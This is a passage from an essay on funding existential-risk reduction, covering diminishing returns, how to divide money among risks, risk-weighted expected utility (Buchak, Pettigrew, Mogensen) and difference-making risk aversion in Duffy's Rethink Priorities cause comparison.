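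*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extended this from single problems to whole fields. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally worth solving. If researchers begin with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. The argument holds only if the problems vary widely in difficulty, their difficulty has little to do with their benefits, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

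Cotton-Barratt found some support in the historical record. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts there may be other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Square-root returns have an η of 0.5, which is low enough to make the gamble with $15 billion the better option.

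### The objection that this assumes the conclusion

Trammell rejects the derivation. He argues that spreading probability evenly over a logarithmic scale simply assumes logarithmic returns, and that other scales would be just as defensible. As spending rises, the chance of success always follows the shape of the chosen scale. An even spread over dollars makes the chance of success rise linearly with spending, so η is 0. An even spread over the square root of the cost gives an η of 0.5, and one over its reciprocal gives an η of 2.

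He also distinguishes the number of problems solved from the good that solving them does. If the tenth discovery in a field matters less than the first, the returns to research diminish faster when measured by value than by the number of discoveries.

The first objection defeats the claim that ignorance alone fixes η at 1, but Cotton-Barratt proposed the flat distribution only as a local approximation and warned that it can't hold everywhere. Someone whose uncertainty about a problem's difficulty spans several factors of ten can reasonably assume that the probabilities change only gradually from one factor to the next. Suppose her best guess is $10 billion, and her uncertainty forms a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Then η is about 0.57 when total spending is $1 billion, exactly 1 at $10 billion and about 1.43 at $100 billion. Logarithmic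 returns are a fair guess for the middle of a field's life, but the guess isn't precise enough to settle whether η is above or below 0.9, which the verdict on the $15 billion gamble depends on.

In one of Cotton-Barratt's own simulations, how quickly returns diminished depended heavily on the number of problems. The problems were equally valuable, each was 5% harder than the one before, and researchers worked on all the unsolved ones at once. If returns were logarithmic, doubling total resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 would have halved the marginal value of research. With 100 problems, it fell only by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, or an η of about 0.9.

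A different assumption about the available opportunities allows any positive curvature. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that cost-effectiveness follows a power law, with a few excellent ways to spend money and many poor ones. If funders take the best first, the amount they can spend before cost-effectiveness drops to a level q is proportional to 1/q^α, so η = 1/α. A smaller α means that outstanding opportunities are more common relative to mediocre ones. If α is 2, η is 0.5, and spending has to quadruple before the next dollar is worth half as much. In the comments on the post, Cotton-Barratt still preferred his own model for the difficulty of making breakthroughs, but thought that a power law might fit research *funding*, because a funder can always find more mediocre research to pay for.

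### Adding safeguards against a single catastrophe

Both models describe a stock of problems or projects from which funders take the best first. Protection against a catastrophe can have a different structure. Suppose the catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails, the safeguards fail independently, and each is equally reliable. Each new safeguard then removes the same *fraction* of whatever risk remains. If p is the probability of catastrophe without any spending and k measures how quickly money reduces it, total spending x gives:

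Chance of survival = 1 − p·e^(−kx)

The next dollar adds pk·e^(−kx) to the chance of survival. The curvature is the percentage by which this falls when x rises by 1%:

η = −x·u″(x) / u′(x) = x·pk²·e^(−kx) / (pk·e^(−kx)) = kx

Trammell reaches the same result in an appendix. He writes the chance of survival as 1 − b·p^x, where b is the initial risk and his p is the factor by which one unit of spending multiplies it. The curvature is then −x·ln p, which equals kx when k = −ln p. This starts at zero and rises without limit as spending grows, so the structure of the problem gives no reason to prefer any particular value of η.

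In this model, the choice between the certain billion and the gamble depends only on how much it costs to halve the risk. The $10 billion from other funders shrinks the benefit of both options by the same factor, e^(−10k), so it does not affect which is better. The initial risk p does not affect this either.

| Cost of halving the risk | η at $10 billion | Gamble's gain ÷ certain gain |
|---|---|---|
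| $1 billion | 6.9 | 0.20 |
| $5 billion | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| $20 billion | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| $100 billion | 0.07 | 1.43 |

The options are equally good when halving the risk costs about $11 billion. If it costs less, the donor should take the certain $1 billion, because that amount already makes a large difference and most of the $15 billion would be wasted on a risk that had almost disappeared. If it costs more, she should gamble. More money from others never makes the gamble better here, because the curvature rises in step with the total, whereas it eventually did on the standard curve with η fixed at 1.

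That changes if the donor doesn't know how quickly spending reduces the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that every $1 billion halves the remaining risk and a 50% chance that every $1 billion removes only 1% of it. If nobody else has spent anything, the certain billion is far better, removing 25.5% of the risk on average against 5.7% for the gamble. After others have spent $10 billion, the gamble is better by about a third. If spending works quickly, the first $10 billion has already removed nearly all the risk and neither option achieves much. Her choice therefore matters mainly if spending works slowly, and in that case the gamble is better. Trammell makes a related point about uncertain curvature, but warns that the uncertainty favours taking risks only if the cause will have more money in future. If it will have less, the steeply bending curves matter most.

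### Dividing money among several risks

When a funder can help prevent more than one catastrophe, diminishing returns also determine how she should divide her money. She should spend each dollar on the risk where it offers the largest marginal gain. As she spends, that gain shrinks until it equals the gain from spending on the next-best risk. From then on, she should keep the marginal gains equal, because otherwise she could do more good by moving a dollar from the risk with the lower marginal gain to the one with the higher.

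Suppose a funder faces two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 1%, and each $1 billion spent on a risk halves it. At first, a dollar spent on the larger risk reduces total risk about ten times as much as a dollar spent on the smaller. The funder should therefore spend only on the larger risk until it falls to 1%, which takes about $3.3 billion, and then split any remaining money equally. With $5 billion, she would spend about $4.2 billion on the larger risk and $0.8 billion on the smaller, leaving a total risk of about 1.1%. An even split from the start would leave about 1.9%.

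Even a funder who has no dislike of risk and cares only about expected survival spreads her money like this, because the first risk becomes harder to reduce as she spends more on it. By the same reasoning, a donor with $1,000 should put it all toward reducing one risk, since her gift is too small to change which risk offers the larger gain.

The rule assumes that the total budget is fixed. If society must also decide how much to spend, it can't just approve every measure whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting catastrophes*, showed that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would pass that test on its own. Measures this large use up a noticeable share of what people have to live on, so paying for one changes the value of the next.

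### How people divide the money

Most people don't follow the rule when asked to divide a budget. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to imagine directing an organisation that fights existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters, with the aim of minimising the chance that any of them happened. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Each person did six of the task's 120 versions, and the analysis covers the 2,072 people who passed an attention check.

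The experiment removed diminishing returns within each risk, since every extra dollar bought the same increase in the chance of surviving that disaster. But humanity has to survive all three disasters, so its overall chance is the product of the separate chances, and a dollar does more good where survival is less likely. For example, if humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance to 9% brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% brings it to only 3.2%.

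To find the best way to split the budget, Elga and colleagues divide each disaster's survival probability s by its addressability a, the amount that the whole budget would add to s, and call the ratio s/a "complacency". Disasters with lower complacency should receive more money. Spending on a disaster raises its complacency, and the best plan brings every disaster that gets money up to the same level, so that the marginal gains are equal.

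Suppose the probabilities of surviving three disasters are 20%, 40% and 60%, and that spending the whole $100 million budget on any one of them would raise its survival probability by 40, 40 or 20 percentage points respectively. The ratios of survival probability to potential gain are then 0.5, 1 and 3. The best plan spends $75 million on the first disaster, $25 million on the second and nothing on the third, which raises the chance of surviving all three from 4.8% to 15%. An even split would raise it to only 11.9%.

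Participants divided the money too evenly. In the first experiment, with 783 people, the researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 when it is split equally among three. The best plans averaged 0.83, while participants' allocations averaged 1.03. People tended to give more to disasters that responded well to money, but they gave too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. The paper reports this evenness for participants' mean allocations, which may exaggerate it. If half of a group gives everything to one disaster and the other half gives everything to another, the group's mean is an even split between the two that nobody chose.

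A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the poor allocations. One group of 797 people saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which made the crucial ratio easy to see. Neither change improved the allocations. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the other. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall chance of catastrophe, so that they don't have to compare projects one by one.

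The participants were members of the public, and professional grant-makers might do better. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that returns to real spending usually diminish, which would make a fairly even division less of a mistake than it was in their tasks. The tasks also often involved very dangerous worlds, with survival probabilities as low as 1%. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the effect of multiplying the chances is modest when every risk is small. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, removing one percentage point from the first risk does only 10% more good than removing one from the second. The same money may remove ten times as many percentage points from the larger risk as from the smaller one, which is a much stronger reason to start with the larger.

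## Risk aversion about how the world turns out

A funder who is risk averse about outcomes gives worse outcomes extra weight, beyond their probability, even if she thinks that every life counts equally. Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility sets out how much extra weight she gives them. A funder can divide her money between several dangers without being risk averse in this sense, since she can do so while weighing each outcome strictly by its probability.

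### How the theory works

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, however many she has already seen. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She would see 50 on average at the second, but Pettigrew thinks she can rationally choose the first.

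Another way to calculate expected value is to rank the outcomes from worst to best, start with the value of the worst, and add each improvement over the previous outcome multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For the second reserve, this gives 0 + 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50.

Buchak's theory adds one step, which is to apply a function r to each of those chances before multiplying:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

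Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, uₙ is the value of the best, and Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the i-th. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.25, so the second reserve is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, and Sheila prefers the certain 49. Much milder risk aversion would lead to the same choice, since any exponent above about 1.03 is enough.

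With r(p) = p², the worse half of the possibilities gets three quarters of the weight and the better half gets one quarter. Because the better half still gets some weight, a large enough prize can make up for a bad worst case.

### Is this only diminishing value?

Sheila may value 100 birds no more than twice as much as 49, because the later birds matter less to her. In that case she is maximising expected utility, like the square-root funder described earlier. But diminishing value can't explain a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, which involves a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

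| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Mogensen (2024) notes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that people tend to prefer B to A but C to D. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers B must think that 11 tickets paying $1 million are worth more than 10 paying $5 million and one paying nothing. If she prefers C to D, she must think the opposite, so no way of valuing the money can justify both preferences.

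Buchak's theory allows someone to prefer both B to A and C to D. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million and r(p) = p². If $1 million counts as 1, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.99, while C is worth 0.020 and D is worth 0.012. B removes any chance of ending up with nothing, but D leaves that chance at 89%. The prize on the first 89 tickets therefore affects which gamble is better, even though it is the same for both gambles in each pair, which violates the independence axiom.

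An orthodox theorist can reply that someone who turns down a guaranteed million and gets nothing also suffers regret, which makes that outcome worse than getting nothing from C. Pettigrew once argued that expected utility theory could capture the preferences of people who follow the risk-weighted rule, but Buchak rejects this claim in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Regret may well explain some choices about money, but it is less helpful for explaining choices about extinction because nobody would be left to feel it.

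### Prudence and venturesomeness

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that someone can know how likely each outcome is and how much she values it, and still have to decide how to pursue what she values. One of her examples is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10% chance, and failure in either is worth nothing. Music is slightly better on average (1 against 0.99), but law is far better (0.98 against 0.1) under the risk function r(p) = p², which squares each chance of success.

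Buchak considers both choices reasonable. Prudence means wanting to keep things from going too badly, and venturesomeness means wanting to keep open the chance that they go extremely well. She thinks no argument can show that one matters more than the other in a life lived only once. But it would be too cautious to choose law if music had a 98% chance of success, and too venturesome to choose music if it had a 0.1% chance.

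She guesses that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half. If r is a power of p, the exponent is then about 2.6. The ratio is 3 for p² and 7 for p³, so p³ is more cautious than she thinks reasonable.

These differences in attitude matter less when people face the same choice many times and the results average out. Extinction can happen only once, so two funders who agree on every probability may still reasonably disagree about funding work to prevent it.

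### Caution on behalf of other people

Buchak allows people less freedom when they choose for others. Her Risk Principle tells the chooser to use the other person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a carpool driver who finds that her back seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission before she drives them. She doesn't need permission to stop and fix the belts, even if this makes them late and they would all rather have taken the risk. Matters of taste require less evidence, so someone buying ice cream for a friend can choose chocolate or vanilla on the slightest hint of what the friend prefers.

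Under this principle, someone who ends up badly off can object that the chooser took too much risk, but someone who ends up well off can't object that the chooser took too little. Buchak admits she doesn't know why this asymmetry exists, and defends it because it fits how people make decisions for others. The principle is therefore a weak basis for an expensive policy, especially one that requires people alive today to give up large benefits.

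She applies the principle to climate policy with a simplified example. If emissions are unrestricted, future people face a 5% chance of severe warming, which is worth −10,000 to them, and otherwise gain 500. Limits on emissions reduce the chance of severe warming to 1% but also remove the gain. Expected value for future people is higher without limits (−25 against −100). But if r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to the edge of what she considers reasonable, their risk-weighted value is higher with limits (−248 against −764).

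Nobody knows how much risk future people would accept, so Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting a large number of them should give much more weight to the worse outcomes. She means people living over roughly the next 200 years. Her view still requires a policy to be worth its cost, unlike strong versions of the precautionary principle.

### What risk-averse donors should fund

In her article on charitable giving, Buchak compares existential insurance, which makes a terrible outcome less likely, with two other kinds of programme. A steady increase programme, such as distributing malaria nets, is almost certain to do a small amount of good. An existential lottery ticket, such as a plan to colonise Mars, makes a wonderful outcome slightly more likely.

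Suppose the world has a 5% chance of a terrible outcome worth −100, a 5% chance of a wonderful one worth 100, and a 90% chance of an ordinary one worth 0. Each programme in the table adds the same expected value.

| Programme | Effect | Gain in expected value | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Terrible outcome falls to 4% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady increase | Ordinary outcome improves by 1.11 | 1 | 1.00 |
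| Existential lottery ticket | Wonderful outcome rises to 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

A donor who is averse to bad outcomes should therefore prefer insurance, even though her own money will probably change nothing. A donor who likes risk should prefer the lottery ticket. Buchak points out that, surprisingly, neither attitude makes the near-certain benefit the best of the three; only aversion to unknown probabilities can do that.

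The ranking depends on the programmes having the same expected value, and a malaria charity with a high enough expected value could still come first. Someone who cares only about the worst case might also prefer a small health benefit that reaches people even in the terrible outcome, because cutting the chance of that outcome to 4% doesn't make it any less terrible.

Risk aversion also gives small donors a reason to divide their money, which diminishing returns do not. Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which will do either 1 or 2 units of good with every $100. Suppose both results are equally likely and one charity's result is independent of the other's. With r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5 and splitting the money is worth about 2.6. If instead one charity is certain to do 2 units per $100 and the other 1, but the donor doesn't know which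 is which, splitting guarantees 3.

But this assumes that nothing else in the world is uncertain. If other donors have given much more to the first charity, a donor who wants to protect the world from a bad result should give her whole $200 to the second. That would reduce the risk in all the donors' combined giving more than dividing her own gift equally would.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

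Preventing extinction counts as insurance only if extinction is among the worst things that could happen. Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of flourishing, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance of extinction, which is worth 0. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.10 to expected value. With the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², it adds about 0.14 to risk-weighted value, so risk aversion makes prevention more valuable.

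Risk aversion has the opposite effect if humanity will probably go extinct anyway. With a 30% chance of survival, the same one-point improvement is worth just 0.06, because the function p² gives less weight to improvements when survival is unlikely.

Pettigrew raises a different possibility, that humanity survives for a very long time in misery, for example because a small oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone. Extinction would then be a middling outcome, and preventing it would make both the best and the worst futures more likely.

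A version of his argument with three outcomes shows how this works. Suppose the future holds misery (worth −10) with 20% probability, extinction (0) with 30% and flourishing (10) with 50%. A programme lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, of which 0.3 goes to misery and 0.7 to flourishing. The formula becomes:

REU = −10 + 10 × r(chance of avoiding misery) + 10 × r(chance of flourishing)

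The programme lowers the chance of avoiding misery from 0.8 to 0.797 and raises the chance of flourishing from 0.5 to 0.507.

| Risk function | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 3.000 | 3.040 | +0.040 |
| r(p) = p² | −1.100 | −1.077 | +0.023 |
| r(p) = p³ | −3.630 | −3.634 | −0.004 |

At r(p) = p³, the donor gives misery so much weight that the extra 0.3 points of it outweigh the extra 0.7 points of flourishing. The programme's value becomes negative above an exponent of about 2.8, slightly higher than the 2.6 that Buchak suggests as a limit. With these numbers, nobody within her range of reasonable attitudes would oppose the programme, though the more cautious would value it much less.

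The objection about diminishing value is stronger here than in Allais's lottery. A risk-neutral funder would also reject the programme if she thought misery was more than two and a third times as bad as flourishing was good. We therefore couldn't tell from a funder's rejection alone whether she was averse to risk or thought suffering mattered more, and the decision would be the same either way.

### Pettigrew's model

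Pettigrew's model has four outcomes and reaches a similar result with much less risk aversion. In the long happy future, the population stays at 10 billion for a billion years, giving a total of 10¹⁹ years of life filled with extraordinary pleasure. The long miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. The other two outcomes are a middling future and extinction within a century, both worth very little by comparison.

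He gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000, the miserable one 1 in 10 million and extinction 1 in 100, and assigns the remaining probability to the middling future. A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion.

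A risk-neutral donor should choose the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion excellent years of life on average. A donor with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5 should instead rank the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. This function represents fairly moderate caution, since with it Sheila would value an even chance of seeing 100 birds the same as seeing about 35 for certain.

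The reversal comes more from discounting the happy future than from extra concern for the worst case. The function p^1.5 weights the miserable future at 1.5 times its probability and the happy future at less than one three-hundredth of its probability. As a result, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, despite being 100 times less likely.

The result therefore depends heavily on how unlikely Pettigrew makes the happy future. In his model, the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.4. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance, the happy one would still be 100 times more likely, but the ranking would not reverse until the exponent reached about 3. Anyone who thinks humanity has a real chance of a very good future can be quite risk averse and still want to prevent extinction.

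For exponents of 1.5 or more, Pettigrew's result holds whatever the initial risk of extinction, and across a wide range of effects the donation might have on that risk. The result is more sensitive to how good the happy future is. If art and science made that future three times as valuable without making the miserable one any worse, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 should again support the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even eight times the value would not be enough to change the result.

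Pettigrew also lets both charities improve the odds of good futures if humanity survives. At an exponent of 1.5, a modest improvement puts the Happy Future Fund ahead, but at an exponent of 2 even a large one does not. He doesn't tell anyone to hasten extinction, and he leaves open whether his argument shows a fault in the theory of value, in consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter morally) or somewhere else.

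### Must everyone adopt other people's caution?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by revising the Risk Principle. He imagines eight mountaineers roped together, whose leader must decide alone whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back. He concludes that someone whose choice could harm a group should combine its members' attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious.

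Pettigrew's version is less strict than Buchak's, because a large majority can outweigh the most cautious people. For instance, a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens think the danger too great. But most people are risk averse, and Pettigrew expects future people to be too. He infers that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

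Mogensen argues that applying people's risk attitudes to total welfare doesn't respect those attitudes. In one example, Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of welfare for certain. The alternative is a gamble that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to get the 5. If r(p) = p² represents their attitude to risk, each values the gamble at 1.25 and prefers the certain 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5, against 4 for the safe option, so anyone who applies their shared attitude to total welfare must choose the gamble that both of them reject.

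Mogensen thinks that to respect people's attitudes to risk, the chooser should work out how much each person's prospects are worth to that person and add up the results, which gives 4 for the safe option and 2.5 for the gamble. A consequentialist can't choose this way, since the gamble is certain to produce more welfare.

In his reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew accepts that the chooser may override what everyone wants. He holds that she has to justify her risk function to the people affected, but not the choice itself. Utilitarianism determines which outcomes are best but not how much caution to use in pursuing them, so her risk function has to come from something other than utilitarianism. Similarly, if Asa and Bea reasonably disagreed about the probabilities, utilitarianism wouldn't determine whose to use.

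Mogensen answers that someone who cares only about outcomes has no moral reason to prefer other people's risk function to her own. Mogensen's argument is stronger, because Pettigrew shows only that a utilitarian *may* adopt other people's caution, and his conclusion about risk-neutral donors requires that she *must* adopt it.

Mogensen's own way of respecting attitudes to risk stops working when a choice affects who will exist. If someone exists in only some of the possible outcomes, her welfare is undefined in the others, so the value of her prospects is undefined too. One could count non-existence as zero welfare, but he finds the idea that a non-existent person has a level of welfare as hard to believe as the idea that she has a height.

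He also considers a method that applies the risk function twice, first to each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, and then to the possible populations. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living, and changing nothing else, lowers the value this method gives a gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because applying the risk function twice can change the ranking of options in ways that have nothing to do with how good they are.

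Almost everyone affected by human extinction would exist in only some of the possible futures. Mogensen's objection therefore removes most of the support for the claim that all donors must be cautious on behalf of future people. It also weakens Buchak's principle for climate policy, because those policies affect who is born. A donor who is cautious only because she is risk averse herself can ignore the objection.

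### Non-identity

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that a choice can also affect which attitudes to risk future people have. They imagine a woman who could have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk averse. The second would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up to like risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she chose wrongly, because the first child's favours waiting and the second's favours having a child earlier.

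One solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if the decision-maker took it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this leads to another odd result. Suppose a parent is choosing whether to raise a child in the suburbs or the city. The child has the same even chance of a happy or an unhappy life in both places, but either life would be slightly worse in the city. A child raised in the city would like risk and so rate the gamble more highly. Under this solution, the parent should therefore choose the city, even though it offers worse outcomes with the same probabilities.

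The objection does less damage to Pettigrew's argument about extinction than to the general idea of deferring to future people. Under his revised principle, the chooser should combine the attitudes of all the possible populations, giving more weight to those that are more likely and extra weight to those that are more cautious. He is certain only that she should avoid a risky option if each possible population's attitudes would lead her to avoid it. Populations can be cautious to different degrees and still favour the same choice. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that all possible populations would be risk averse. If some were not, the answer would depend on the exact weights, which Pettigrew does not specify.

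They also offer a simpler explanation of why the lead mountaineer should turn back, which is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This explains why it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without knowing how she feels about risk. Pettigrew has to exclude such cases by limiting his principle to choices that could cause harm. If the simpler explanation is right, the mountaineering case doesn't support averaging attitudes.

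### Preventing misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply applies even to a donor who is very risk averse herself. If she fears a long miserable future, she can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

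In the three-outcome example with r(p) = p³, raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point, in the proportions used above, is worth 0.006. Moving one percentage point from misery to flourishing is worth 0.27, about 45 times as much. Raising the risk of extinction would therefore be the better use of a donor's money only if misery were extremely hard to prevent.

Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect that. More realistic means, such as weapons for a future great-power war, might leave survivors in a much worse world.

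These replies make a strong case against trying to hasten extinction, but they don't restore the full value of preventing it, because a sufficiently risk-averse donor can still see survival as a bad gamble. Such a donor has reason to favour work that improves the long-term future over work that only makes survival more likely.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that Buchak's theory can also count against keeping humanity alive in order to learn more and gain new abilities. They imagine two planets whose civilisations have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², one planet's gamble is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather go extinct, which is worth 0. If it waits before going extinct, it has an even chance of being able to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well.

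Under the theory, extinction now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting looks sensible because it might replace another gamble worth −2 with an outcome worth 0. The possibility of a middling result cuts the weight on utopia by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, but cuts the weight on dystopia by only about half, from 0.51 to 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is reason enough to abandon the theory. It is at least a serious problem, because waiting adds only the power to prevent a gamble that is worse than extinction under the theory.

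## Aversion to having made no difference, and to unknown probabilities

Evie, the donor with $1,000 in the opening section, can accept that work against extinction has the highest expected value of anything she could fund and still give her money to a malaria charity. If she funded work against extinction, her donation would almost certainly make no difference, and children she could have protected from malaria would be left at risk.

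This attitude, called difference-making risk aversion, also affects how people divide their donations. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who is choosing between a charity that distributes bed nets and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks the nets do slightly more good on average, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two charities' results are independent, splitting his money between them instead of giving it all to the nets lowers his chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%.

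### One's own difference and the state of the world

In the interview *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Greaves pointed out that Evie's reason for avoiding work on extinction only makes sense if she is averse to risk in how much difference she herself makes. Risk aversion normally concerns how good the world is, and Greaves expected that kind of risk aversion to favour work on extinction.

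Under Buchak's formula, the same gift can have very different values under the two attitudes. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, a gift raises this by one in a million, and the donor's risk function is r(p) = p². If she applies the function to the state of the world, the gift is worth 1.8 times its expected value, because it makes the worst outcome less likely. If she instead applies it to the difference she makes, the gift is worth a millionth of its expected value, because it is so unlikely to make a difference.

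### The Rethink Priorities study

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities estimates how much these attitudes change the comparison between causes. She compared bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries, campaigns to free hens from cages, two ways of improving the lives of farmed shrimp, and projects against existential risk. She measured results in disability-adjusted life years, each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and converted the suffering of animals into human equivalents.

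The projects against existential risk are hypothetical. The "risky" one has a larger effect on average than the "conservative" one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to make things worse. Duffy modelled each project twice, with benefits lasting roughly 100 to 1,000 years in one version and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the other.

Duffy used three models of difference-making risk aversion. One of them, *difference-making risk-weighted expected utility*, which she built with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's formula to the change a project makes. Duffy measures a donor's caution by the minimum chance of saving 1,000 people that the donor would need to prefer it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor needs a 1% chance.

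*Weighted linear utility*, adapted from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson, gives an outcome more weight the worse it is. Under the risk-weighted rule, the extra weight depends only on how an outcome ranks against the others.

In both of these models, a project against existential risk does good only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under *expected difference made*, a project also does good by lowering the probability of a catastrophe. The donor is then cautious because little is known about the size of that reduction, which makes this model a form of ambiguity aversion.

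The table gives the value of spending $1,000, converted from the logarithmic scores in the corrected version of the study. The units differ between columns, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

| Intervention | Expected value | Risk-weighted, 5% threshold | Weighted linear, moderate aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, long-term | 100,000 | −200,000 | −250,000 |
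| Conservative existential-risk project, long-term | 40,000 | −6,300 | −6,300 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 1,600 | 130 | 160 |
| Risky existential-risk project, near-term | 1,600 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,300 | 630 | 400 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, near-term | 630 | −63 | −40 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 40 | 7 | 7 |
| Bed nets | 20 | 16 | 13 |
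| Road safety laws | 20 | 7 | 4 |

The long-term projects against existential risk have by far the highest expected value, but for a donor with a 5% threshold, all four projects are worse than doing nothing. Even a much less cautious donor, who needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10, would fund none of them.

Cage-free campaigns fare much better, because hens can very probably suffer and the campaigns reach so many of them. Of the levels of caution Duffy tested, only the highest level of weighted linear aversion made the campaigns worse than doing nothing. Aversion to having made no difference can also change rankings within a single cause. Lobbying for road safety laws has about the same expected value as bed nets but only about a 24% chance of success, and low to moderate aversion cuts its relative value by at least half.

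### How large the discount is

An example shows why a 3% threshold has such a large effect. Suppose the donor's risk function r(p) is a power of the probability p, and she is indifferent between a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people and saving 10 for certain. Then r(0.03) × 1,000 = 10, so the exponent is ln 0.01 / ln 0.03, or about 1.31. She therefore values a 3% chance of success at a third of its expected value, and a one-in-a-million chance at about 1/76 of its expected value.

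A discount can make a project worse than doing nothing only if the project might also cause harm. Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a smaller chance of causing an equally bad one. This donor divides the weight of success by 76 and multiplies the weight of harm by 1.31, so the project is worse than doing nothing if its chance of causing a catastrophe is more than about a hundredth of its chance of preventing one. A risk-neutral donor would support the project as long as it was more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

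Few people could be confident that a real project is a hundred times more likely to help than to backfire. The negative figures in the table therefore depend heavily on the assumption that these projects can do harm, as well as on the donor's dislike of achieving nothing.

### Corrections and limits

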